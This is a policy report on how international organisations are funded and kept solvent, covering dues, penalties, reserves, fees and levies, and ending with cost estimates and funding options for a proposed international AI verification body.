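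Members sometimes choose to pay more. ITU's *Countries increasing their contributions* lists increases between 2018 and 2022 from 30 to 35 units for the United States, 14 to 20 for China and 3 to 11 for Brazil. In the provisional choices for 2028–2031, the total fell by only a quarter of a unit, though 42 members had replied so far.

The system's weakness is that no member has to choose a class that matches the organisation's needs. The price of a unit has not risen since 2006, so inflation has reduced its value, and China pays a far smaller share than its economy could support. A state can also choose a high class and then not pay. The limit on cuts does not prevent this, and the state keeps its vote until it owes two years' dues, as at the UN.

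### Interest and advance payment

In 1992 the Secretary-General asked the Ford Foundation to assemble a group to advise on the UN's finances. According to *A victim of its own popularity?*, the group's chairs were Shijuro Ogata, a former Japanese development banker, and Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. In *Financing an effective United Nations* (1993), Ogata, Volcker and colleagues proposed that members pay their dues in quarterly instalments and that the UN charge interest on late payments.

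One delegate raised a sensible objection to quarterly instalments in the UN Fifth Committee in 1993. The delegate said they would probably not change the behaviour of states that paid late, and that countries which paid in full each January might switch to paying quarterly, leaving the UN with less cash in the spring. The delegate thought charging interest deserved study.

ITU's *Arrears, Special Arrears Accounts and Cancelled Special Arrears Accounts* (2022) explains that the ITU already charges interest on late dues, at a yearly rate of 3% from the fourth month of the year and 6% from the seventh. At those rates, China would have owed about $20 million in interest for holding back some $550 million until late December 2024, enough for a finance ministry to notice. But a government that has decided not to pay its dues will probably not pay the interest either. The American debt of $1.31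 billion would grow by about $79 million a year, with little practical effect, although the interest could bring the loss of a vote closer if it counted as arrears.

Some evidence suggests that penalties work. CEB's *Assessed and voluntary contributions* reports that reviews across the UN system in 1991 and 1992 found the two existing penalty schemes very effective, but found the benefits of rewards for early payment doubtful in all but one case. Both reviews are old, and neither tested a penalty on a large state that was refusing to pay for political reasons.

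UN members have known about these ideas for decades. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (1993) thought its reports from the 1980s might have made the financial crisis less serious if anyone had paid attention. In 2005 the European Union conceded in the UN Fifth Committee that members were unlikely to agree on incentives or penalties. It asked that the UN at least deduct a debtor's credits from its debt, and members accepted a version of that 21 years later.

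A more modest rule is to require payment in advance, as the ITU does for its members' yearly shares. In 2026 only 11 UN members paid before the January bills went out, according to the United Nations. An organisation that collected next year's dues by December could cut its plans before hiring anyone if dues fell short.

Moving to advance payment would be expensive for late payers such as the United States, because Congress would have to approve roughly two years' dues at once. The US delegate has defended the country's payment cycle in the Fifth Committee, according to United Nations coverage. Britain announced at the same meeting that it would align its payments with the UN's financial year from 2022, which suggests that some governments will make a smaller adjustment without a penalty. A new organisation could avoid the problem by collecting the first year's dues before it opened.

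### Faster loss of votes or services

The ITU treats companies more strictly than states. It suspends a company that takes part in its technical work if the company has not paid within 180 days of the due date. It expels the company 90 days after notice of the suspension unless the two have agreed on a repayment plan. A state that does not pay loses only its vote, and only after two years.

| Ordinary ITU arrears | End of 2015 | June 2022 | Change |
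|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and other non-state members | 16.3 million francs | 7.5 million francs | −54% |
| Member states | 8.5 million francs | 10.4 million francs | +23% |

The ITU credits its stricter rules for part of the improvement among companies. The comparison somewhat overstates the rules' effect, because the ITU also wrote off debts it could not recover and found it hard to collect from companies it had expelled. Still, the threat of losing access seems to have worked better than the distant threat of losing a vote.

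States could apply similar rules to themselves, but a monitoring body has few services it can safely withdraw. A telecommunications company wants to take part in setting standards, while a government under inspection may welcome an end to inspections. The body could instead bar a state that owes dues from its governing board, or stop sharing inspection data with that state, while continuing to inspect it.

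Even a strict rule will not worry a state that does not value the organisation. The test ban commission takes away a member's vote if its dues are still unpaid after one year, and the American officials in charge in 2007 did not seem to mind. A strict rule can also punish states that are unable to pay. Nauru, whose ITU dues are now under 20,000 francs a year, owed 1.9 million francs in 2022, much of it presumably interest. The ITU lets debtors keep their vote if they follow an agreed repayment plan, which can last up to 15 years for the poorest countries. In 2025 the UN Committee on Contributions repeated its advice that UN members in arrears should submit multi-year payment plans too.

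### Multi-year and automatic budgets

A budget that covers more years gives opponents fewer chances to cut funding. The UN budgeted for two years at a time until it switched to annual budgets in 2020, and the Afghanistan mechanism has now faced cuts in two successive autumns. The ITU adopts two-year budgets within a four-year financial plan. But a parliament that approves money once a year can still stop its country's payments partway through a multi-year budget.

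Under the convention that set up the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the previous year's budget level continues if members do not adopt a new budget in time. In the Fifth Committee, a state that blocks consensus gets the Advisory Committee's lower figure. Under a rule like WIPO's, it would get last year's figure, so an investigation that already had 14 posts would keep the money for them.

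The rule would not help a new investigation, which has no previous budget to continue. It might even have helped Russia at the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018. If that year's budget had continued automatically, states with doubts about the new investigation team could have blocked the team's funding without endangering the rest of the organisation's work.

Continuing the old budget automatically also helps states that want budgets to stay flat. If prices rise by 3.8% a year, as the IAEA recently assumed, an opponent that blocks a new budget three times in a row cuts the old one by about a tenth in real terms. A treaty could adjust the continuing budget for inflation. It could also let a two-thirds majority adopt a larger budget, so that the automatic one applied only when two-thirds of members could not agree.

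### Reserves and gap-filling clauses

These rules may reduce the amount that goes unpaid or get a late payer to pay sooner. If a large contributor still refuses to pay, the organisation needs another source of cash.

A simple formula gives the time that a reserve can buy:

Months of cover = 12 × reserve ÷ yearly shortfall

Suppose the reserve equals half the yearly budget and a member with a 22% share stops paying. The cover is 12 × 50 ÷ 22, or about 27 months. A lower ceiling makes the same reserve last much longer:

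| Share that goes unpaid | Cover from a reserve of a quarter of the budget | Cover from a reserve of half the budget | Extra bill if the others fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 60 months | 11% |
| 15% | 20 months | 40 months | 18% |
| 22% | 14 months | 27 months | 28% |
| 42% | 7 months | 14 months | 72% |

The last row shows the UN's position if neither the United States nor China paid. The formula optimistically assumes that all other members pay on time. By this measure, the UN's existing reserves would cover unpaid American dues for almost ten months, but in practice they run out faster.

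A large reserve is expensive to build. To save half a year's budget over five years, members would have to pay 10% more each year. They might also be tempted to take the money back, as the Assembly did with cash from closed peacekeeping missions. A determined government can also withhold its dues until the reserve runs out. An American presidential term lasts 48 months, so if a president refused to pay from the start, a reserve that covered 27 months would run out before the next election. With a 10% ceiling, the same reserve would outlast the term.

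Gap-filling clauses make the other members responsible for the missing money. Under the treaty of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, if a member fails to pay its part when the fund calls for capital, the fund makes a larger call on all its members. In an organisation financed by dues, such a clause would make the other members pay 28% more if a member that owed 22% of the budget paid nothing.

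Governments would find it difficult to defend paying extra to cover a defaulter's dues in their parliaments, and the arrangement would give the defaulter an excuse, since the work would continue without its money. Some other members might then refuse to pay as well, leaving a larger gap for the rest. Members would more easily accept a clause that capped the extra bill at, say, 10% of their normal dues and treated it as a loan, which the organisation would repay when the defaulter settled its debt. If the rules also set a low ceiling on any one member's share of the budget, extra bills of that size would cover nearly all of the loss.

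### Payment and influence

The main objection to spreading the cost is that powerful states will not join an organisation unless their influence matches what they pay. The origin of consensus budgeting at the UN gives this some support. At the International Hydrographic Organization, the tonnage table that sets each member's dues also sets its number of votes.

Palme replied that reducing the largest payer's share also makes everyone else less dependent on that payer. A large state may be able to accept such an arrangement and still do well. At the ITU, for example, the United States holds less than a tenth of the units, and in November 2026 its candidate won a second term as head of the organisation with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. But the ITU manages radio frequencies that every country needs, and it does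 not investigate its members. Washington might expect more control over a body that could accuse it of breaking a treaty.

Giving a state more influence does not guarantee payment either. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto a peacekeeping mission, and the UN charges them a higher rate for peacekeeping than for its regular budget. China's rate, for example, is 23.8% for peacekeeping and 20% for the regular budget. The United States has the same veto but pays less for peacekeeping than the UN charges it.

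Political scientists have found that states which lack control through votes often try to gain it through money. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham (2015) argues that compulsory dues fit collective decision-making more easily than voluntary contributions do. *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham's study of climate funds, supports this. It shows that funds attached to development banks gave rich states more votes. At funds within the UN system, where equal voting is the norm, rich states instead sought rules that let them earmark their contributions.

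Policy disagreements seem to drive much of this. Bayram and Graham's *Financing the United Nations* found that a state is more likely to pay through dues when it agrees with the governing majority and through voluntary contributions when it does not. The paper drew on two experiments and the history of American funding for the UN up to the 1980s. By 2021, donors had earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion in funding, according to Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024).

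Donors can change what an organisation does by earmarking their contributions. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) reports that far-right governments that fund the UN refugee agency are much more likely than other donors to pay for the return of migrants, which is not one of the agency's main aims.

A lower ceiling could therefore give a large contributor more control. If the UN cut the American share from 22% to 10%, the United States would save more than $400 million a year. It could then offer that money as grants for the programmes it liked, which would give it more say over how the money was spent than it had when it paid into the common budget. A monitoring body that adopts a low ceiling also needs a limit on earmarked contributions, particularly for the work of choosing whom to inspect.

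## Income that does not come from member dues

WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, would lose less than 4% of its income if all its member states stopped paying their dues. Nearly all its money comes from fees that inventors and companies pay it to process applications for patents, trademarks and designs. Other international bodies have collected money from oil companies, carbon-credit projects, air passengers and the states they inspect.

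| Income | Who pays | Who collects | Yearly yield | Legal basis | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO fees | Applicants for patents, trademarks and designs | WIPO, partly through national patent offices | About 450 million Swiss francs | Treaties on international applications | Applicants, by filing less, or states, by leaving the treaties |
| Oil spill compensation | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea | The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds | A few million pounds in quiet years, far more after a large spill | A 1992 convention and national laws | States that do not report their companies |
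| Adaptation Fund | Carbon-credit projects, which give up 2% of their credits | The World Bank, which sells the credits | Once tens of millions of dollars, later almost nothing | The Kyoto Protocol | Buyers, if they stop wanting credits |
| Unitaid ticket levy | Air passengers | Airlines, for national treasuries | Roughly €200 million in France before 2025, only part of it for Unitaid | National tax laws | Each country's parliament |
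| Chemical weapons inspections | States that own the weapons | The chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | About $3 million billed a year, 1999–2001 | The Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspected state, by delaying destruction or payment |
| Iraq weapons inspections | Iraq, from its oil sales | The UN, through an account it controlled | About $78 million on average, 1996–2002 | Security Council resolutions | Iraq, by not exporting oil, or the Security Council |

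### Fees from willing customers

WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million francs over the two years, 96% of it from fees. The international patent system, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one application, alone brings in 76%. Members' dues come to 35.2 million francs.

Applicants pay because they want the service, so WIPO does not have to wait for parliaments to approve most of its money. But its income depends on demand. WIPO expects 560,100 patent applications in 2026–2027, each bringing in an average of about 1,280 francs in fees. If applications fell a tenth short of that forecast, it would lose about 72 million francs, twice what all its members pay in dues. To be safe, it bases its budget on its chief economist's low forecast.

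WIPO's fee income still depends on the two countries that matter most to the UN's cash flow. Applicants from China and the United States filed about 45% of international patent applications in 2024. But thousands of separate firms pay the fees, and each would lose something by stopping. To cut off the fees from American applicants, the US government would have to leave the patent treaty or stop its own companies from using it.

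Governments also still decide how WIPO may spend the money. Its members reviewed the proposed 2026–2027 budget sector by sector and asked for changes, according to a WIPO budget document. *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that the United States wanted to remove all references to the UN's development goals, but most other members disagreed and the references stayed. A monitoring body that collected its own fees would have the same kind of governing body, which could block spending on a particular investigation.

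Most monitoring bodies cannot rely on fees because the parties they inspect would not willingly pay them. A government accused of massacres, for example, will not request and pay for an inquiry. Fees can work where the inspected party needs the result, as a shipowner needs safety certificates to trade.

### Levies on companies and transactions

The oil pollution funds compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year owes a contribution. The state reports the company's name and tonnage, and the funds bill the company directly. The state owes nothing unless it has chosen to take on the company's debt.

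This system has collected nearly all the money it has billed, but it depends on governments to pass the necessary laws and file reports. Some have failed to report for years, which makes it hard to bill their companies. The United States never joined the current system and has its own spill fund. The levy also helps the oil industry by spreading the cost of accidents. Companies would have less reason to accept a levy for an inspectorate that could shut down their plants.

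The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, depended for its income on the price of carbon credits. It received 2% of the credits from emission-cutting projects under the Kyoto Protocol. A credit sold for over €10 in early 2011 but less than €1 by the end of 2012. The price fell because the European Union, the main buyer, had too many permits of its own and restricted the credits it would accept. The fund has relied mostly on voluntary contributions since then. A newer carbon market under the Paris Agreement sets aside 5% of credits for adaptation, but the larger share does not protect the fund from another fall in price.

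Unitaid, an agency that works to make medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and more widely available, began in 2006 with money from a levy on airline tickets. France introduced the levy that year, and several other countries followed. Each government taxes its own departing passengers and decides how much to pass on, although people often call the levy international. France raised its ticket tax sharply in 2025, mainly to support its own budget. Revenue also depends on air travel, which collapsed in 2020 during the pandemic, when an agency fighting infectious diseases especially needed the money.

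### The shipping levy at the IMO

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, has come close to adopting a much larger levy. Under its Net-Zero Framework, ships that missed their emission targets would have to buy "remedial units". The proceeds would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The plan is the best recent test of whether governments will agree to an international charge on companies, although the money was not meant for inspectors.

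Members approved the framework by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. China, India, Japan and the EU countries supported it, and mostly oil producers opposed it. Members still had to formally adopt it that October.

The United States campaigned to stop them. A State Department spokesperson said the government was preparing "tariffs, visa restrictions, or port levies" in case the plan succeeded (E&E News, *Trump threatens to use tariffs to derail global climate measure*). A week before the vote, three cabinet members said in a joint statement that the plan unfairly burdened the United States (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*).

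Members then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). Some of the 57 had supported the framework in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Adjourning needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If only the 49 had supported the framework, it would have had 46% of the vote.

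The IMO (2025) said that members would use the extra year to work towards consensus. But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations raised a new objection, that the part of the pollution treaty the framework would amend does not cover mandatory payments. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the IMO put off the decision again on 4 December 2026, until 2027.

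Members approved the outline of a weaker text as the basis for further talks in April. Companies could invest in emission-cutting projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The United States still rejects any mandatory levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

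The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because the levy would depend on governments to enforce it against ships. But the levy's supporters have lost at least two years and may end up with a system that collects much less.

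The American campaign also shows the limits of fairer dues, because the United States pays only small dues to the IMO but could still threaten other members' trade and travel. A powerful state has many ways to prevent a levy from being adopted, though a government may find it hard to stop companies from paying once the levy is in place.

### Charging states that own chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that owns chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for the full cost of inspecting their destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. This seems fair to the many members that never had such weapons. But the owners included the United States and Russia, which had enough influence to weaken the rule.

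*From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007) explains that the disputes began with how to define an inspector's daily pay. For example, a salary of $73,000 a year comes to $200 a day over 365 days, but about $332 a day over 220 working days. The large weapons owners rejected calculations based on working days, and members settled on 365 days. In this example, the owners would refund only about 60% of the pay for each working day, and all members would cover the rest through their dues.

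Members agreed to charge for eight or ten extra days per inspection to cover planning and report writing. Kelle calls the disputed sums almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons, so the states that owned them could have paid.

Late payment was the next problem. Under its financial regulations, the OPCW sends invoices after an inspection, so it has to pay its inspectors first and wait to be reimbursed. *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared what the OPCW had expected with what it received. The table gives running totals since 1997.

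| By the end of | Expected in budgets | Billed | Collected | Share of bills paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $8.2 million | $5.9 million | $0.2 million | 4% |
| 1999 | $14.8 million | $9.2 million | $4.4 million | 47% |
| 2000 | $19.9 million | $12.6 million | $8.9 million | 71% |
| 2001 | $23.5 million | $15.1 million | $12.1 million | 80% |

States eventually paid most of their bills. In June 2002 they owed just over $2 million for inspections in the previous two years, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. American officials told the auditors that both their government and Russia's had struggled to find a budget to pay from. The OPCW was partly to blame, because it sent some invoices late and others with mistakes.

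By the end of 2001, the OPCW had billed $8.3 million less than it had budgeted for, and another $3 million in bills was unpaid. It had based its forecasts on the destruction plans of the states that owned the weapons, and the State Department said those plans overstated the work by 30% or more. When a destruction plant opened late, the OPCW did not receive the reimbursements it expected but still had to pay its staff.

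The OPCW completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001, and it froze hiring. This was partly because of the missing refunds, but it had also underestimated salaries and counted on dues from members that had not paid for years. It expected refunds to cover only about 5% of its 2002 budget. Missing refunds would do much more harm to an inspectorate that relied on them for most of its income.

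This income also shrinks as the inspectors succeed. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023, so few weapons remain that states can be billed for.

### Iraq's oil money

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and ordered Iraq to pay the commission's costs. Iraq refused offers that year to let it sell limited amounts of oil under UN control, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Fact Sheet*, so there was no income to take the money from.

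By the end of 1993 the commission had spent nearly $80 million. Iraq had paid none of it, and Saudi Arabia had contributed at least $30 million. Saudi Arabia was within range of Iraqi missiles, so it had an interest in the inspectors' work. The figures come from unnamed sources in a newspaper column, Deseret News' *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993).

The Security Council also took Iraqi money that other governments had frozen. Under its *Resolution 778 (1992)*, proceeds from Iraqi oil went into an account controlled by the UN. The American ambassador called this a "reasonable and proportionate response" to Iraq's refusal to cooperate (Aita, *Frozen Iraqi Oil Assets Seized to Pay U.N. Bills*, 1992).

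The inspectors' finances improved in December 1996, when Iraq began exporting oil under a programme that paid for food and medicine. The UN received the proceeds and set aside 0.8% for weapons inspections. By September 2002 the programme had earned about $56.2 billion, according to a UN update, so the inspectors' share was about $450 million, or $78 million a year. UNSCOM had needed only $25–30 million a year in cash, according to the UN's history of the commission.

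Governments lent UNSCOM aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much as the cash it used. Relying on this support left UNSCOM open to misuse. Press reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for its own eavesdropping. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue. This secure income made it less dependent on the governments that most wanted to know what it found.

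Iraq could still interrupt the income by stopping its oil exports, as it did for a month in April 2002. A fall in exports affected the inspectors less than the food programme, because the inspectors' share was larger than they needed. In October 2002 the UN expected oil revenue of $4.2 billion over six months. This was too little to cover all the approved humanitarian contracts, but the inspectors' share came to almost $34 million.

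The money did not protect UNMOVIC's access or its mandate. Its inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and did not return. For the next four years it wrote regular reports but had no substantial work, because Security Council members could not agree on how to close it, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008). If it had depended on yearly dues, somebody would have had to justify its budget much sooner.

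Its savings were soon sought for other purposes. The account held $345.9 million at the end of 2004. In *Letter dated 20 June 2005 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (2005) proposed taking out $220 million, most of it for Iraq's development fund and the rest for Iraq's UN dues. The Security Council also used more than $2 million to pay Iraq's debts to the nuclear inspectorate, according to UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency*.

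In November 2006 Iraq's foreign minister asked for another $40 million from UNMOVIC's account to buy and renovate diplomatic buildings in New York. He complained that UNMOVIC's spending was of "no practical benefit". His letter is attached to Annan (2006), *Letter dated 4 December 2006 from the Secretary-General*, which put the remaining balance at $105.7 million. Iraq had a good case for getting its money back, since the inspections had ended. But the Security Council could have emptied the account just as easily while the inspectors were still needed. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007 and sent the unspent money to Iraq's development fund.

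### Who chooses the inspector

The chemical weapons and Iraqi cases provide little evidence for critics' worry that inspectors will go easy on an inspected party that pays them. In early 2003 UNMOVIC criticised Iraq's cooperation but did not confirm American claims that Iraq had active weapons programmes. In both cases an international body employed the inspectors, and the inspected state could not reward them for a favourable report.

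The risk is much greater when the inspected party hires its own inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did.

The economists then ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the common pool contributed. Plants also have less power over a regulator than states have over an international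 body. Still, the results suggest that inspected parties can safely fund inspections if they do not choose the inspector or set the fee.

### Endowments and trust funds

An endowment is money that an organisation invests permanently, spending only part of its value each year. The endowment it needs is the yearly income it wants divided by the share it spends. An organisation that spends 4% a year needs $25 for each dollar of yearly income, and one that spends a more cautious 3% needs about $33.

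| Work to be funded | Yearly cost | Endowment at a 4% draw |
|---|---|---|
| Congo commission of inquiry | $3.9 million | $98 million |
| Test ban commission, 2025 budget | $139 million | $3.5 billion |
| UN human rights office, 2025 regular budget | $258 million | $6.5 billion |
| Nuclear inspectorate (IAEA), 2026 regular budget | €442 million | €11.1 billion |

An endowment for the test ban commission would cost about as much as the UN's regular budget for 2026. Governments that struggle to pay yearly dues are unlikely to pay 25 years' worth at once. The United Nations University in Tokyo has an endowment, which began in the 1970s with a Japanese pledge of $100 million. At a 4% annual draw, $100 million would provide $4 million a year, enough for one small inquiry.

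A partial endowment would be cheaper, but the test ban commission would still need about $770 million to permanently replace a member that pays 22% of its budget. A reserve of half a year's budget would cost $70 million and cover the same gap for 27 months. A reserve is therefore better value if the missing member is likely to return. An endowment makes sense only for a small core of work that must never stop.

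A market crash that cuts the fund's value by a fifth also cuts a 4% draw by a fifth, which is almost as bad as losing the UN's largest contributor. Inflation can erode the fund more slowly. If the fund earns 5% a year while prices rise by 3%, drawing 4% a year shrinks it in real terms.

The money also has to be held somewhere, and a government may be able to seize or freeze it there. Iraq lost control of its oil money in 1992 because other governments held it, and the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghan central bank reserves in New York after the Taliban took power in 2021. An international organisation normally has legal immunity from such seizures, but banks can still refuse to serve it. In early 2025 the International Criminal Court reportedly paid its staff three months in advance because it expected American sanctions. Spreading the money across several countries and currencies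 would reduce this risk, although banks everywhere are wary of losing access to the dollar.

### The Syria mechanism's change of funding

Most UN investigations have no fees, levies or endowment, so they depend on voluntary contributions or member dues. The General Assembly created the mechanism that collects evidence of crimes in Syria in December 2016, and at first the mechanism had to raise voluntary contributions. Since 2020 it has received money from the UN's regular budget, which member dues fund.

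While donors funded the mechanism, Russia and Syria could criticise it but could not use budget talks to take away its money. The drawbacks were that the mechanism could not plan beyond its donors' pledges and that many donors opposed Syria's government.

Under the regular budget, every UN member, including Russia and China, owes a share of the mechanism's cost, and no government can end that obligation by declining to renew a grant. But the mechanism is now exposed to hostile votes, hiring freezes and the Advisory Committee's cuts.

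The move probably made sense in 2020, because the mechanism's supporters could win the votes and the United States, the largest contributor, was still paying. It would have looked less attractive in 2025, when the United States paid no regular dues. The mechanism can still accept voluntary contributions, and even small ones are useful during a hiring freeze.

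## Funding an international AI verification body

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states and companies keep an agreement on AI. None exists yet, but in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission urged UN members to consider a body that would set standards for the most capable AI models and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) notes that the call resembles an earlier proposal from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

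The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China together owe 42% of the UN's regular budget and lead the world in developing AI. A verification body without them could find money elsewhere, but it would have no right to inspect most of the AI development it was meant to monitor.

### What the money would buy

Most verification plans focus on the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models. Training creates or improves a model through enormous calculations, and a large training run needs thousands of these expensive chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors can therefore count the chips and watch the data centres that house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 methods, including sensors that estimate how much computing a chip has done. Testing a company's public products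 would be cheaper but would miss any system that a company or government kept to itself.

Staff would probably be the largest expense at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive, while the on-chip monitoring features that many proposals rely on are not ready. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that secure versions were two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the chips, along with tamper-proof cameras and secure ways to send data to headquarters. The body would also have to compete with AI companies for engineers who can tell a permitted calculation from a forbidden one.

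No detailed costing of an international AI verification body seems to exist. The closest is Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), which uses the budgets of 20 existing organisations as a guide. Curl estimated that a body that enforces AI standards would cost about $50–500 million a year, and one that only summarises research would cost $5–50 million. These ranges are wide and predate the more intrusive plans of 2025 and 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the costs of individual methods but gives no dollar figures.

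The breakdown below shows how a body might spend $300 million a year. Every figure in it is an assumption. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works roughly 1,700 of them. Keeping one inspector on duty in each of 100 data centres therefore takes about 500 inspectors.

| Expense | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 500 people at $200,000 each | $100 million |
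| Engineers and security specialists | 150 people at $500,000 each | $75 million |
| Cameras, sensors and secure links | $500,000 for each of 100 sites | $50 million |
| Research on better monitoring | – | $35 million |
| Travel, satellite images, legal work and administration | – | $40 million |
| Total | – | $300 million |

The total cost depends most on the number of sites. With 300 data centres instead of 100, it would double to $600 million. It also depends on the hours inspectors work. The American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and doing the same at 100 data centres would cost $40 million rather than $100 million. But no inspectors would be there at night, and a data centre can run a forbidden calculation at any hour.

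Salaries are the other large uncertainty. The $500,000 budgeted for each engineer includes overheads and is well above what the UN pays, but the leading AI companies may offer more. Doubling that figure would add $75 million. An organisation with its own treaty could set its own pay scale, which is a good reason not to make the body part of the UN Secretariat.

### What the proposals say about money

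Curl complained in 2024 that proposals for an international AI organisation often neglected funding. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does address funding, but in only one sentence. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above a certain size and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities.

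An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the organisation. Its members would pay the whole regular budget through dues, on a scale they set. If the two split a $300 million budget equally, one missed payment would remove half of it, a larger share than the UN would lose if both countries stopped paying.

The Council would adopt the budget by consensus, so either government could also block it, even with its payments up to date. The article on funding provides for no reserve and no penalty for late payment, and it sets no procedure for when the two governments cannot agree on a budget.

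The design is easier to defend if one sees the treaty as a bargain between two rivals, the United States and China. Each would run its own verification using its intelligence services, and the organisation would pass all its information to both. If either walked out, the agreement would probably collapse even if the organisation still had money. But a government could also stay in the treaty and keep the organisation's budget too small. Other members, which have smaller intelligence services, would then lose most of their ability to check on the two largest powers.

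Other plans are modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson proposed in 2025 that the UN convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The process would start with talks between the United States and China, and the agency would open by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could likewise begin with a few dozen of the largest data centres, which would keep its early budgets low.

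A third group of proposals would charge AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, without choosing their evaluator, and that a public body approve the fund's budget and fees. This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. But Curl estimated that auditing about 45 leading AI companies at $200,000 each would bring in only around $10 million a year, or 3% of a $300 million budget.

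*An IAEA for AI* (2026), a private individual's open letter, asks Anthropic to give a new agency its first $1 billion, enough for 40 months at full spending. A third party would hold the money until a set number of other contributors joined. The agency's first funding would still come from a company it was supposed to inspect, which the letter admits would raise fears of capture. Governments could still usefully apply the same holding arrangement to their own first payments.

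Taxes on AI could raise much more, but many people already have plans for that money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the sector would give regulators a steady income. It also lists American proposals to spend such revenue on displaced workers, infrastructure and a public wealth fund. A parliament that has just created an AI tax to benefit its own voters may be reluctant to send part of the revenue abroad.

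### How the UN funds its scientific panel on AI

The UN already has one new AI body, and governments gave it almost no money of its own. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to find the panel's support staff "within existing resources and mandates". The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

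According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel borrows its secretariat from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. All three face financial pressures unrelated to AI, such as the American withdrawal from UNESCO.

When Guterres presented his list of experts in early 2026, a journalist asked how a UN that expected to run out of money in July could support a panel due to report that month. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He also expected members to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. Members changed the rule on credits that June, but the United States had still paid only a small part of what it owed.

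One advantage of the arrangement is that the panel has no budget line of its own that a hostile state could propose deleting in the Fifth Committee. Opponents will get another chance to end the panel at the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may decide whether it continues.

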